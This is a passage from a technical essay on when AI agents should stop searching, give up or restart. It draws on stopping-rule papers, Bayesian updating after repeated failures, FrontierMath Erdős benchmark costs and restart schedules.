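To calculate a bound, the agent must know what family of distributions the payoffs come from. Kalayci and colleagues note that no single rule can stay within a fixed distance of the optimum for every conceivable distribution. Their worked example is the exponential family, in which small payoffs are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. If the average payoff is μ and each answer costs c, the reservation value is

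z = μ × ln(μ/c)

If the average payoff μ is 10 and each answer costs 1, the stopping threshold is about 23, and an agent that knows μ needs ten answers on average to reach it. An agent that does not know μ instead uses its sample average plus a safety margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. As long as the bound holds, its expected shortfall relative to the agent that knows μ is at most about μ, up to logarithmic factors.

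Those factors can matter. The theorem's safety margin starts at 50% and, if the agent allows a 5% chance of error, stays there for about the first 370 answers. Even if the sample average were exactly right, this margin would raise the stopping point from 23 to 41 and the average number of answers from 10 to 58. The agent would then lose about 7 on average instead of gaining 23. For practical use, Kalayci and colleagues chose a margin that shrinks faster.

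Assuming the wrong family of distributions is a more serious problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 100,000 and the others follow the exponential distribution above. The true reservation value is then about 99,000, but an agent that assumes an exponential distribution would usually stop within the first hundred answers, without seeing the large payoff or any sign of it.

### Applying the bound to language models

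Reward scores add a complication, because the same score can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score into an estimated probability that a user would accept the answer. Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of the model's own scores on the prompt, and an answer at or above it counts as certain to be accepted. For an answer with a lower score v and a benchmark k, the probability is

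2 × e^v / (e^v + e^k)

The fraction comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that people prefer one option to another. An answer one point below the benchmark has a 54% chance of being accepted, and an answer two points below has a 24% chance.

Once it has a minimum number of answers, the algorithm repeats four steps after each new one:

1. It takes the exponential of every score and fits an exponential distribution to those above the median.
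2. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on how far this upper tail extends. The lower bound gives a cautious estimate of the benchmark, and the upper bound gives an optimistic estimate of the answers still to come.
3. It uses both estimates, and the cost of an answer, to calculate an upper bound on the reservation value.
4. It stops if the acceptance probability of the best answer so far is at least that high.

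Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 100 from HH-RLHF, two public datasets for training and testing assistants. They used four small open-weight language models and two reward models, and generated 960 answers for each combination of prompt and language model. They scored each method by acceptance probability minus the cost of the answers. The algorithm nearly always scored at least about as well as the best fixed N, without being given that N in advance. When both methods used the same number of answers on average, the algorithm found the better answer more than 54% of the time at most of the cost levels.

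The paper's main result is that its method uses 15–35% fewer generations at equal quality, with larger reductions at higher quality targets. This result comes from a variant that stops when the best answer reaches a target acceptance probability set by the user, without using a reservation value. It is therefore evidence that adapting to the prompt is better than a fixed N, but only indirect evidence for the reservation-value rule.

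The benchmark also removes rare large payoffs, because every answer above the 99th percentile counts as equally good. That seems reasonable for a chatbot's replies, but it would be a poor assumption for an agent looking for an unusually fast algorithm, since most of the value may lie in the top 1% of results, or the top 0.01%.

### When one result predicts another

An agent tuning a program's settings can learn more from each attempt, because similar settings tend to give similar results. Bayesian optimisation methods use this similarity. After each test, the agent updates a probability model and uses it to choose the next test. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a bell curve of likely results for every untested setting.

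*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop. For every untested setting, the agent calculates the expected improvement over the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero improvement. It stops when no setting's expected improvement exceeds the cost of testing it. This is equivalent to Weitzman's stopping rule, with the reservation values recalculated after each test. The agent has to express costs and results in the same units. If it would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 0.01 in accuracy, each second counts as 0.00001 in accuracy.

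Xie and colleagues prove that an agent using this rule does at least as well on average, after costs, as one that stops after its first test. The proof covers choosing the next setting either by reservation value or by expected improvement per unit of cost. With either method, every test before stopping has an expected improvement at least equal to its cost, so on average the improvements cover the cost of the tests. Average total spending therefore cannot exceed the cost of the first test plus the improvement available at the start.

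This guarantee is modest, although several existing rules did worse than immediate stopping in the experiments. No stronger guarantee can hold in every case, because stopping immediately is optimal when tests are expensive enough. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the agent may lose by stopping too early. The new rule is a form of the one-step rule, so it may cause the agent to skip a test that is worth making only because of what it would reveal about other settings.

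The guarantee also assumes that the probability model is correct. Early in a search, the model can change a lot from one test to the next, which may trigger an unwarranted stop. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues therefore prevented every rule from stopping during the first 20 tests. In the harder synthetic problems, they also averaged the stopping signal over 20 rounds.

On artificial problems with eight settings, where the model was correct by construction, the rule came close to the best stopping time chosen in hindsight. On LCBench, a collection of results for 2,000 neural-network configurations on each of 35 datasets, the rule was competitive on about 75% of the datasets, and most of the exceptions had fewer than 10,000 examples. When combined with choosing settings by reservation value, the rule ranked among the top three methods on 80–90% of the larger datasets, depending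 on the cost level, and on 60–74% of all datasets.

Results were weaker on NATS-Bench, which covers 32,768 neural-network designs. The rule came close to the best result possible in hindsight on one image dataset but did somewhat worse on the other two, probably because the model fit them poorly. Some competing rules often failed to stop before the experiment's limit of 200 tests.

A Gaussian model also makes the strong assumption that extreme payoffs are very unlikely. It gives a result at least five standard deviations above the mean a chance of less than one in three million. An agent that relies on such a model will hardly ever continue in the hope of an extraordinary result, even if one exists.

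A bad result can give an agent a reason to stop only if the agent is still learning the distribution of payoffs. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a person who opens search results without knowing how good the page is, so each item also changes her estimate of the rest. She stops after a very good item, because the others are unlikely to beat it. She may also stop after a very bad one, because the page no longer seems worth reading. She continues after a mediocre one. The number of items she opened therefore doesn't show whether she was satisfied or gave up.

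### Guarantees without a prior

An agent in an unfamiliar field may have no reason to choose any particular model or family of payoff distributions. *Robust Sequential Search* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2020) works out what such an agent can still guarantee. The agent starts with a positive fallback, draws one payoff per round from a fixed but unknown distribution, and can always return to its best payoff so far. The only penalty for drawing is delay, since each round multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor β.

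One way to judge a stopping rule is to divide what it earns by what an agent that knew the payoff distribution would expect to earn. The rule's score is the lowest value of this ratio under any distribution and after any history of draws.

By this standard, every rule that does not randomise fails. If the agent takes its fallback at once, it may miss a payoff thousands of times larger. If it always continues and nothing better exists, it searches forever and gets nothing. A rule such as "try ten times, then stop" also fails, because after the tenth draw the agent is in the same position as one that never searches. An agent that stops at random avoids both extremes, since it always has some chance of stopping and some chance of continuing.

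The simplest case is a success-or-nothing search, in which at most one payoff is better than the fallback. The agent stops as soon as it finds that payoff. Until then, if there is no known limit on how large the payoff could be, it should stop in each round with probability

(1 − β)/(2 − β)

At β = 0.99, the chance of stopping at each step is just under 1%, so an agent that finds nothing makes another 100 draws on average. If nothing better exists, this delay halves the expected value of its fallback. If an enormous but very rare payoff exists, the agent earns on average half of what the informed agent would, because it may stop before the payoff arrives. In either case, its expected payoff is at least half the optimum.

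In a general search, a still larger payoff may exist even after the agent finds something better. The agent should stop with the same probability at each step, whatever it has found. It can now lose half by stopping before a large payoff arrives and half of what remains by waiting after it has arrived, so the guarantee falls to a quarter. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk leave open whether a rule that uses the full history could guarantee more than a quarter.

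Knowing the largest possible payoff lets the agent guarantee much more. It can guarantee two thirds of the optimum if its fallback is at least a sixth of that maximum, and three quarters if its fallback is at least a third. These figures hold for both general and success-or-nothing searches, if β is not too low. In general searches, an agent that knows the maximum should be more likely to stop when its best payoff is higher. Even a fallback of about 1/89 of the maximum is enough to raise the guarantee for general searches from a quarter to a half.

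Oddly, when payoffs have no upper limit, the rule also gives an agent that has drawn 1,000 worthless payoffs the same probability of stopping as one that has drawn none. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk explain that no history can rule out every distribution in which something much better is still to come. But a history can make such distributions very unlikely, and an agent with any view about likelihoods would want to use that evidence.

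Another limitation is that the method leaves out fees, since most software agents pay for each attempt. An early draft of the paper extended the method to fees, but the later version lists them as an open question. Auster and Che, whose agent minimises its maximum regret, include fees. With one box, a prize of 1,500 and a fee of 10, always opening the box risks a regret of 10, and choosing at random with the best probability lowers that only to 9.93. With a fee of 1,000, never opening the box risks a regret of 500, and randomising lowers that to 333. Randomising therefore helps little when the fee is small relative to the prize.

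Auster and Che also show that, for any search rule, the worst case has at most one prize. If there are several prizes and all are removed except the one in the box that costs least to open, a searcher who knew the contents would do just as well, but the agent can only do worse.

### Searching for something that may not exist

The agent may not know whether there is anything worth finding. Malladi (2025), in *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*, models an inventor who tests designs that vary along one dimension, such as the dose of a drug. The inventor knows that quality lies between 0 and 1 and that similar designs have similar quality. She wants to minimise her worst-case loss, where loss is the gap in quality between the best design she finds and the best that exists, plus the cost of her tests.

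At each step, the searcher plans a set of tests spread evenly over the range where a better design could still exist. She plans for the case in which no test beats her best find so far, while the untested designs are as good as they could be. She then runs one of the tests and plans again with the result. If the result is very bad, nearby designs are bad too, so she either stops or moves to a different part of the range.

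Suppose that each test costs 0.05, that the range of designs has a length of 1, and that quality can change by at most L over that length. If she stops at once, she could miss a perfect design, which is a loss of 1. If she makes k tests and finds nothing, an untested design could still have a quality of L/(2k), so her worst-case loss is

L/(2k) + 0.05k

When L is 1, she should plan three tests, for a loss of about 0.32. When L is 4, she should plan six, for a loss of 0.63. When L is 11, even the best search plan has a loss of 1.05, which is worse than stopping at once, so she shouldn't search.

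As quality gets harder to predict, the searcher therefore plans more effort, then suddenly none. Malladi finds that the searcher also stops when designs are very similar, once she has tested at least one, because the rest can hardly be better. A searcher who looks only one test ahead stops sooner than one who plans the whole search. These results depend on knowing L, but an agent working on an unfamiliar problem might have little idea of its value.

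The rule changes if the searcher knows that a good design exists, perhaps because a competitor has already made one. *Rediscovery* (Banchio and Malladi, 2025) studies a searcher who knows that some design has a quality of 1 and wants the best guaranteed payoff after costs. With L at 1 and a cost of 0.05 again, she should accept a quality of 0.80 on her first test. If the result is only 0.70, she can rule out half the range and should then require at least 0.87. Each failure narrows down where the good design could be, so she becomes more demanding. In Malladi's model, where there may be nothing to find, a bad result can instead be a reason to give up.

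### Comparing assumptions and guarantees

| Rule | What the agent must know or assume | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first 37% | The number of candidates, which arrive in random order and cannot be recalled | About a 37% chance of getting the best one |
| Upper confidence bound (Kalayci and colleagues) | The cost of an attempt and the family of payoff distributions | For exponential payoffs, an expected shortfall of about the average payoff, apart from logarithmic factors |
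| Expected improvement against cost (Xie and colleagues) | A correct probability model of the results, and their value in units of cost | On average, no worse than stopping after the first test |
| Random stopping (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk) | A positive fallback, independent draws, and delay as the only cost | Half the optimum in success-or-nothing searches, a quarter in general |
| Evenly spread tests (Malladi) | The highest possible quality, and how fast quality can change between similar designs | The lowest worst-case loss of any rule that does not randomise |

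These guarantees use different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the rules. A guarantee of a quarter of the optimum can be far better than a guarantee of doing no worse than stopping after the first test when large payoffs exist and the first test finds nothing.

An agent that has done many similar searches can probably use its records to estimate a family of distributions or a model, and it should then use one of the first two rules that allow for costs. But those records are also a sample and may be missing the same rare payoffs. Random stopping gives the agent some chance of finding a payoff that it couldn't have predicted from its records. However, it does badly in ordinary searches, where an agent that already has the best available payoff can expect to lose half of that payoff's value by waiting for a better one.

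## How repeated failure lowers the chance of success

An agent that keeps failing may be unlucky, or it may be attempting something impossible. For example, the code it is searching may not contain the bug, or the conjecture it is trying to prove may have no proof. A single failure rarely shows which is true, but each one makes it more likely that the task is impossible.

Let p be the agent's initial probability that the target is attainable. If it is, each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. If it isn't, every attempt fails. An attainable target produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, and an unattainable one produces them with certainty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the target is attainable after n failures:

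p_n = p(1 − q)^n / (p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p)

The next attempt then succeeds with probability q × p_n. This is the hazard rate, the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far. The update is easier to do by hand with odds, because each failure only requires multiplying by 1 − q the odds that the target is attainable.

### Stopping after nine failures

Suppose the agent assigns a 50% probability to the target being attainable, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each attempt costs 300, the prize is worth 10,000, and the fallback is worth zero.

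| Failures so far | Chance that the target is attainable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected payoff of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 500 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 4.2% | 422 |
| 6 | 34.7% | 3.5% | 347 |
| 8 | 30.1% | 3.0% | 301 |
| 9 | 27.9% | 2.8% | 279 |

Another attempt is still barely worth its cost of 300 after eight failures but not after nine, so the agent stops after the ninth. By then, the payoff needed to break even has risen from 6,000 to about 10,700.

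This plan has a 31% chance of winning the prize and takes 7.6 attempts on average, which makes it worth 794. If the agent instead knew that every attempt had a 5% chance, it should keep trying until it won, and the pursuit would be worth 4,000. The first attempt has a 5% chance in both situations. But if that 5% reflects a 50% chance that the prize is unattainable, an agent that treated it as fixed would keep trying forever in half of cases.

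Stopping after nine failures can be a mistake, since the target still has a 28% chance of being attainable. Before the first attempt, the agent has a 19% chance of eventually abandoning an attainable target. It accepts this risk because, on average, further attempts would cost more than they bring in.

The stopping point depends heavily on the initial probability. If that probability is 90% instead of 50%, the agent should stop after 29 failures. Banchio and Malladi compare a student with a homework problem, who knows that a solution exists, to the researcher who first solved it without knowing that. For the student, p is 100%, and no number of failures will change it, although she may reasonably start to doubt her own success rate.

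A more capable agent should often give up sooner, because its failures are stronger evidence that the target is unattainable. If the success rate on an attainable target were 50% instead of 10%, the agent in the example should stop after only four failures.

### Why looking one attempt ahead is enough

The table applies the one-step rule, which can make an agent stop too early in some problems but not in this one. A success ends the pursuit, so the agent only chooses how many failures to accept before stopping. To value any such plan, multiply each planned attempt's expected payoff, net of its cost, by the chance of reaching that attempt, then add the results. In the example, the first attempt adds 200 to the total, the ninth adds less than 1, and a tenth would subtract about 14.

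Each failure lowers the chance of success, so every term after the tenth would be negative too. No plan can make up the loss on the tenth attempt with gains on later ones. This is the monotone case described earlier.

The argument holds only if a failure never improves the prospects of later attempts. If a failed proof attempt produces a lemma that makes the next attempt easier, the first attempt can be worth making even if its own expected payoff is less than its cost.

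### Looking for a lost object

A classical problem in search theory shows how an unsuccessful search can also be good news. Somebody has lost an object that may be in one of several places or may be gone. She can search one place at a time, and may miss the object even when it is there. She has to decide where to look and when to give up.

Suppose someone is looking for a memory stick that has a 60% probability of being in her study, 20% of being in her car and 20% of having been thrown away. Each search of the right place has a 50% chance of finding it. The stick is worth 100, and each search costs 15. She should search the study first and, if that fails, search it again. If the second search also fails, the stick is more likely to be in the car than in the study, so she should search the car third and return to the study fourth. If each earlier search has failed, the chances of success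 on these four searches are 30%, 21%, 18% and 17%. A fifth search would have only a 13% chance, so its expected gain of 13 would be less than its cost of 15, and she should stop. By then, the probability that the stick was thrown away has risen from 20% to 53%.

At each step, the searcher looks where the chance of finding the object is highest relative to the cost of looking. If two consecutive looks are in the wrong order by this measure, swapping them saves money on average. Auster and Che's order for boxes that hold at most one prize is the special case in which a single look always shows whether the object is there.

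The one-step rule gave the right stopping point for the memory stick, but it can fail when searches are thorough. When the prize was hidden in one of ten boxes, no single box was worth opening, but the whole search was worthwhile. The same can happen when the object may be gone. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the stick is in each of two rooms, a look costs 45, and a look always finds the stick if it is there. Searching one room and then stopping loses 5 on average, but planning to search the second room if the first is empty gains 8 on average, because an empty first room raises the probability that the stick is in the second to 67%.

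This depends on how likely the object is to exist. If there were a 40% chance that the stick was gone, not finding it in the first room would raise the chance that it was in the second from 30% to only 43%. That would be too low to justify a second look, so the agent should not start searching.

### When one success leads to more

Some successes lead to further gains. A data source that has been useful once will probably be useful again, and a new proof technique may settle related problems. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a choice of this kind. An agent divides its time between a safe option, which pays a steady income s, and a risky option that may be good or bad. A good option pays lump sums of average size h at random moments, at an average rate of λ per period, so it yields g = λh per period on average, which is more than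 s. A bad option never pays, so the first lump sum proves that the risky option is good.

While the agent waits for it, the probability p that the option is good falls at the rate λp(1 − p), which is the update above in continuous time. An agent that compares only current income should switch to the safe option when the risky one's expected income, gp, falls to s. That gives the one-step cutoff:

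p = s/g

Keller and colleagues show that an agent that also counts later income should persist until p reaches a lower cutoff:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here μ is r/λ, where r is the interest rate per period.

With a safe income of 300 per period and lump sums of 10,000 arriving at a rate of 0.1 per period, g is 1,000 and the one-step cutoff is 30%, as in the first example. At an interest rate of 1%, the better cutoff is 3.75%. An agent that starts at 50% reaches 30% after about 8 periods without success and 3.75% after about 32. At an interest rate of 10%, later income matters less, so the better cutoff rises to 17.6% and the agent should give up after about 15 periods.

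The one-step rule goes wrong here because it undervalues success. An agent that succeeds gets 10,000 at once and also learns that the option is good, so it can earn 1,000 per period from then on instead of 300. At an interest rate of 1%, the extra 700 per period is worth 70,000. Adding the immediate 10,000 makes the prize 80,000, and the one-step cutoff becomes 300 / (0.1 × 80,000), which is 3.75% again. An agent can therefore keep the simple rule if it includes everything that success would make possible in the prize, though in practice that may be the hardest number to estimate.

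If N agents each have a copy of the same risky option, see one another's results and maximise their joint income, μ + N replaces μ + 1 in the formula. With four agents, the cutoff falls to about 1%, because one breakthrough benefits all of them. If each agent cares only about its own income, it prefers to let the others experiment. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, they give up at 3.75%, just as a single agent would. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) changes the model so that even a poor risky option succeeds occasionally, which makes a first success encouraging but inconclusive. In that model, when other agents are present, at least some persist beyond the single-agent cutoff.

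### Sixty-eight open problems

In mathematics, a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded, and nobody knows beforehand whether a model can solve a given open problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty from the 652 problems still open there. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, within $300 and 72 hours. Some conjecture may be impossible to either prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case every attempt at it will fail.

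Five models made one attempt at each conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

They then ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures again, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. This brought the number solved to five, at a total cost of over $220,000. The model made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

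| | Spending | Conjectures solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, at $300 per attempt | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | about $44,000 |
| Extra attempts only | about $200,000 | 3 more | about $67,000 |

An agent deciding whether to continue needs the marginal cost, in the last row. The average includes two cheap solutions that it already has.

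The true marginal cost may be even higher. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices during the benchmark run, so the testing software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. One of the three later solutions, a disproof of problem 1, actually came from this run at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it was over budget. With that solution and the correct prices included, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or about $12,000 each. The remaining $183,000 or so produced only two more, at roughly $90,000 each.

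Neither figure shows how quickly returns fall as attempts accumulate, because the extra attempts were not systematic. They cost an average of about $1,400 per completed attempt, so part of the rise in cost per solution comes from bigger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom also tried some conjectures more often than others, and spent some of the money on attempts cut short by technical failures. Solving some conjectures more than once cost only about $2,700 in total.

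The figures also leave out the value of what a solution might lead to. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think a single insight could settle all seven, though this would surprise them. An agent that took this possibility seriously would add part of the value of the other six to the value of solving the first.

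### Some problems are much easier than others

The repeated attempts had very uneven results.

| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 7.3%. If every attempt had that chance, the probability of solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be about one in 7 million. The success rate must differ greatly between problems, so a 3% average is a poor guide to any one of them.

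The variation in the chance of success between problems also affects how to interpret the other models' scores of zero. If GPT-6 Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, an equally good model would have a 13% chance of solving none of the 68, and four zeros would be only moderate evidence that the other models are weaker at this task. But GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried. An equally good model would almost certainly have solved at least one of those two, so the zeros are much stronger evidence.

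An agent facing a new problem can represent this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown success rate. It has a mean, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and a weight, which is the number of past attempts that the initial belief counts for. After n failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is

mean × weight / (weight + n)

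For example, a mean of 3% and a weight of 1 give a probability of about 87% that the success rate is below 1%, with the rest spread thinly over higher rates. One failure lowers the chance of success from 3% to 1.5%, and three lower it to 0.75%. At $300 per attempt, the break-even payoff starts at $10,000 and rises by $10,000 with each failure, reaching $40,000 after three. With a weight of 100, three failures would raise it only to $10,300.

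The Erdős results fit a small weight better. If the reported totals include the benchmark run, as they appear to, GPT-6 Astra made about 120 further attempts at conjectures it had failed to solve in that run and succeeded in two, or 1.7%. On the three it had solved, counting problem 1, it succeeded in 9 of 11 further attempts. With a mean of 3% and a weight of 1, the predicted chances of success on the second attempt are 1.5% after a failure and 51.5% after a success. The comparison is rough because the later budgets were larger, but a first failure clearly predicted a lower chance of success on the second attempt.

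The shape of the prior matters even more when the prize is large, because priors that look equally reasonable at the start can lead to very different stopping points. In the first example, where the target was either attainable at 10% per attempt or not at all, a prize of 1 million would justify continuing until 56 failures, and a prize of 10 million until 77. Under the Beta distribution, at the same cost per attempt, the limits are 99 and 999 failures. The chance of success in the first example eventually falls by about a tenth with each failure, but it falls much more slowly under the Beta distribution because some low success rate always remains plausible.

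These updates apply only to a particular model working in a particular way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. Those failures were good evidence that the same model would fail again on a similar budget, but weaker evidence about what a better model could do. This difference can be a reason to wait for a better model.

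An attempt can also fail because the proof must be written in a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalising it. Such a failure suggests that the budget was too small more than that the mathematics was too hard, and a longer attempt might do better than another one of the same length.

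### When only the successes are public

An agent can estimate its initial chance of success from other people's results, but people mostly announce what worked, which can greatly distort the calculation. In the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts cost $465, or about $233 per solution. Including the 66 failures, at $300 each, raises the cost to about $10,000 per solution, more than 40 times as much. Failures make up most of the total partly because there are so many of them, and partly because an agent that doesn't succeed usually spends its whole budget.

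OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. It did not report how many problems went unsolved. Willison (2026) noticed the omission in a post with the same title, although he read the $2,000 as the cost of each solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there had been failures, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An agent that divided the total by ten and expected each solution to cost $200 would start far too many attempts. It might also mistake its failures for bad luck, because it would expect to succeed soon.

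To update on evidence using Bayes' rule, the agent needs to know how likely that evidence was under each possible success rate. A company that solves one problem in ten can announce ten solutions after trying about 100 problems, and a company that solves one in 1,000 can do so after trying about 10,000. If the agent doesn't know how many problems the company tried, the list of solutions shows that those ten problems were solvable but hardly helps the agent tell which success rate the company has.

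OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, part of its October release, reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing and that the company was also publishing statistics on attempted problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9.3%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is 5.9% of the problems attempted.

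Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each unsolved problem used as much computing as a solved one, then counting the unsolved problems, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That range is probably too low, since failures tend to take longer.

Even a known success rate applies only to the problems it was measured on. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a public database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of only 1–2%, and that the successes were concentrated among the easier problems. An agent should therefore prefer results from a similar model and budget, on problems that someone chose before the attempts began, as Bloom did.

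The same bias can arise in an agent's own records. If the agent shortens its log by deleting abandoned attempts and keeping only its solutions, it will later overestimate its chance of success and underestimate the resources a success takes. It needs to record the task, the model, the resources used and the result for every attempt, including failed ones. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that evaluations in AI mathematics research record the resources used and any human help along with the finished proof.

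## Continuing, restarting or switching to another task

So far an attempt has been a single step that either succeeds or fails. But an attempt at a proof or a program can last for hours, and the agent can abandon it partway through, then restart the task or switch to another.

The choice depends largely on how the hazard rate changes during a run. If X is the number of hours that a run needs to succeed, the hazard rate in hour t is

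P(X = t) / P(X ≥ t)

which is the chance of success in that hour, given no success before it.

If the hazard rate is constant, as in the 1% gamble, an old run and a new one have the same prospects, so restarting changes nothing. If it rises, the agent should persist. In the example where a prize was certain to be in one of ten boxes, restarting would mean forgetting which boxes were empty. If the hazard rate falls, a new run may have better prospects. This can happen when a random choice near the start decides whether a search goes well, because a search that is still running after a long time probably began with a bad choice.

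Restarting helps only if the hazard rate falls because of something a new run would change. A new run does not remove evidence that the target may be unattainable, such as GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures to solve some Erdős conjectures.

### One hour or a hundred

Suppose a run has a 20% chance of succeeding in one hour and otherwise takes 100 hours. An agent that never restarts takes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.2

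hours on average. An agent that restarts after every unsuccessful hour needs five runs on average, or 5 hours. It may be unlucky, but its chance of needing more than 20 hours is only about 1%.

The hazard rate in this example is 20% in the first hour, zero for the next 98 hours and 100% in the last. An agent that is 96 hours into a run should finish it, because the remaining 4 hours are fewer than the 5 that restarting would take on average. Setup time makes restarting less attractive, but for an agent one hour into a run, each setup would have to take almost 19 hours before continuing was better. Without setup time, restarting at that point is faster on average even if only slightly more than 1% of runs are quick.

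For any cutoff t, the average time to success is

E[X | X ≤ t] + t × P(X > t) / P(X ≤ t)

The first term is the average length of a successful run, and the second is the time spent on runs the agent cuts off. With a cutoff of one hour, the total is 1 + 4 = 5 hours. With a cutoff of ten hours, it is 1 + 40 = 41 hours, because the agent spends nine extra hours on each failed run with no benefit.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that an agent that knows the distribution of X should use the same cutoff every time. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain why in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*. The agent already knows the distribution, so it learns nothing from a failed run. It faces the same problem as before, so the same cutoff is still best.

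The gain from restarting can be unlimited when run lengths have a heavy tail, where very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. In one of Ashur and Har-Peled's examples, the probability that a run lasts i seconds is proportional to 1/i². The average run is infinitely long, but an agent that restarts every second finishes in about 1.6 seconds on average. If instead every length between two limits is equally likely, the hazard rate (the chance that a run still going is about to finish) rises over time, so the agent should never restart.

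### Restarting without knowing the distribution

An agent usually doesn't know how long a successful run should take. Ashur and Har-Peled show that doubling the cutoff after each failure, a natural approach, can be arbitrarily slower than using the best cutoff, because a few unlucky runs commit the agent to very long ones.

Luby and colleagues instead proposed run lengths that follow a universal sequence:

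1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The agent extends the sequence of runs by repeating all the runs so far and then adding one twice as long as the longest. The total time spent on each run length stays equal to within a factor of two, so a fair share of the agent's time goes to runs of about the right length, whatever the right cutoff is.

If the best fixed cutoff takes T units of time on average, the universal sequence takes at most a constant multiple of T × log T. The logarithmic factor appears because the agent divides its time among several run lengths, and the number of lengths grows by about one each time the total time doubles. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy can guarantee a better result when the distribution is unknown.

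Ashur and Har-Peled offer a simpler method that nearly always achieves the same bound. Before each run, the agent picks a random cutoff, choosing t units with probability 6/(π²t²). About 61% of runs have a cutoff of one unit, 15% have a cutoff of two, and a few have very long cutoffs. Many machines can follow this rule at once without coordinating.

For the run that takes one hour or 100, the averages are as follows, with one hour as the unit.

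| Strategy | Average time |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 80.2 hours |
| Double the cutoff after each failure | 52.1 hours |
| Random cutoffs | 15.7 hours |
| Universal sequence | 7.0 hours |
| Restart every hour | 5.0 hours |

The universal sequence does so well partly because its shortest run happens to be the ideal length. If the agent used one minute as the unit, its average time would rise to about 29 hours. Even a rough idea of how long a good run takes is therefore useful, and an agent can often get one from similar problems. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose one schedule for a set of similar problems. Programs for logic puzzles and scheduling already use the universal sequence, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restarts to planning a robot's movements.

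The agent can also pause a run instead of ending it, and resume it later if short runs keep failing. Ashur and Har-Peled note that this improves the average by at most a constant factor. Pausing still seems sensible for a software agent that can save its state with little overhead, since it can try a fresh start first without losing work.

### One long proof attempt or several

A restart in these models discards everything from the previous run. A language model working on a proof builds up partial results, which it would lose by starting over. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) measured how this loss affects the choice between one long attempt and several shorter ones.

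The program h1 lets a model edit a proof in Lean, search a library of known results and see the errors after every edit. When the model submits its file or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate checker examines the proof. If the checker rejects it, another call to a language model summarizes the record, and work continues from the current file. The loop normally ends only when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

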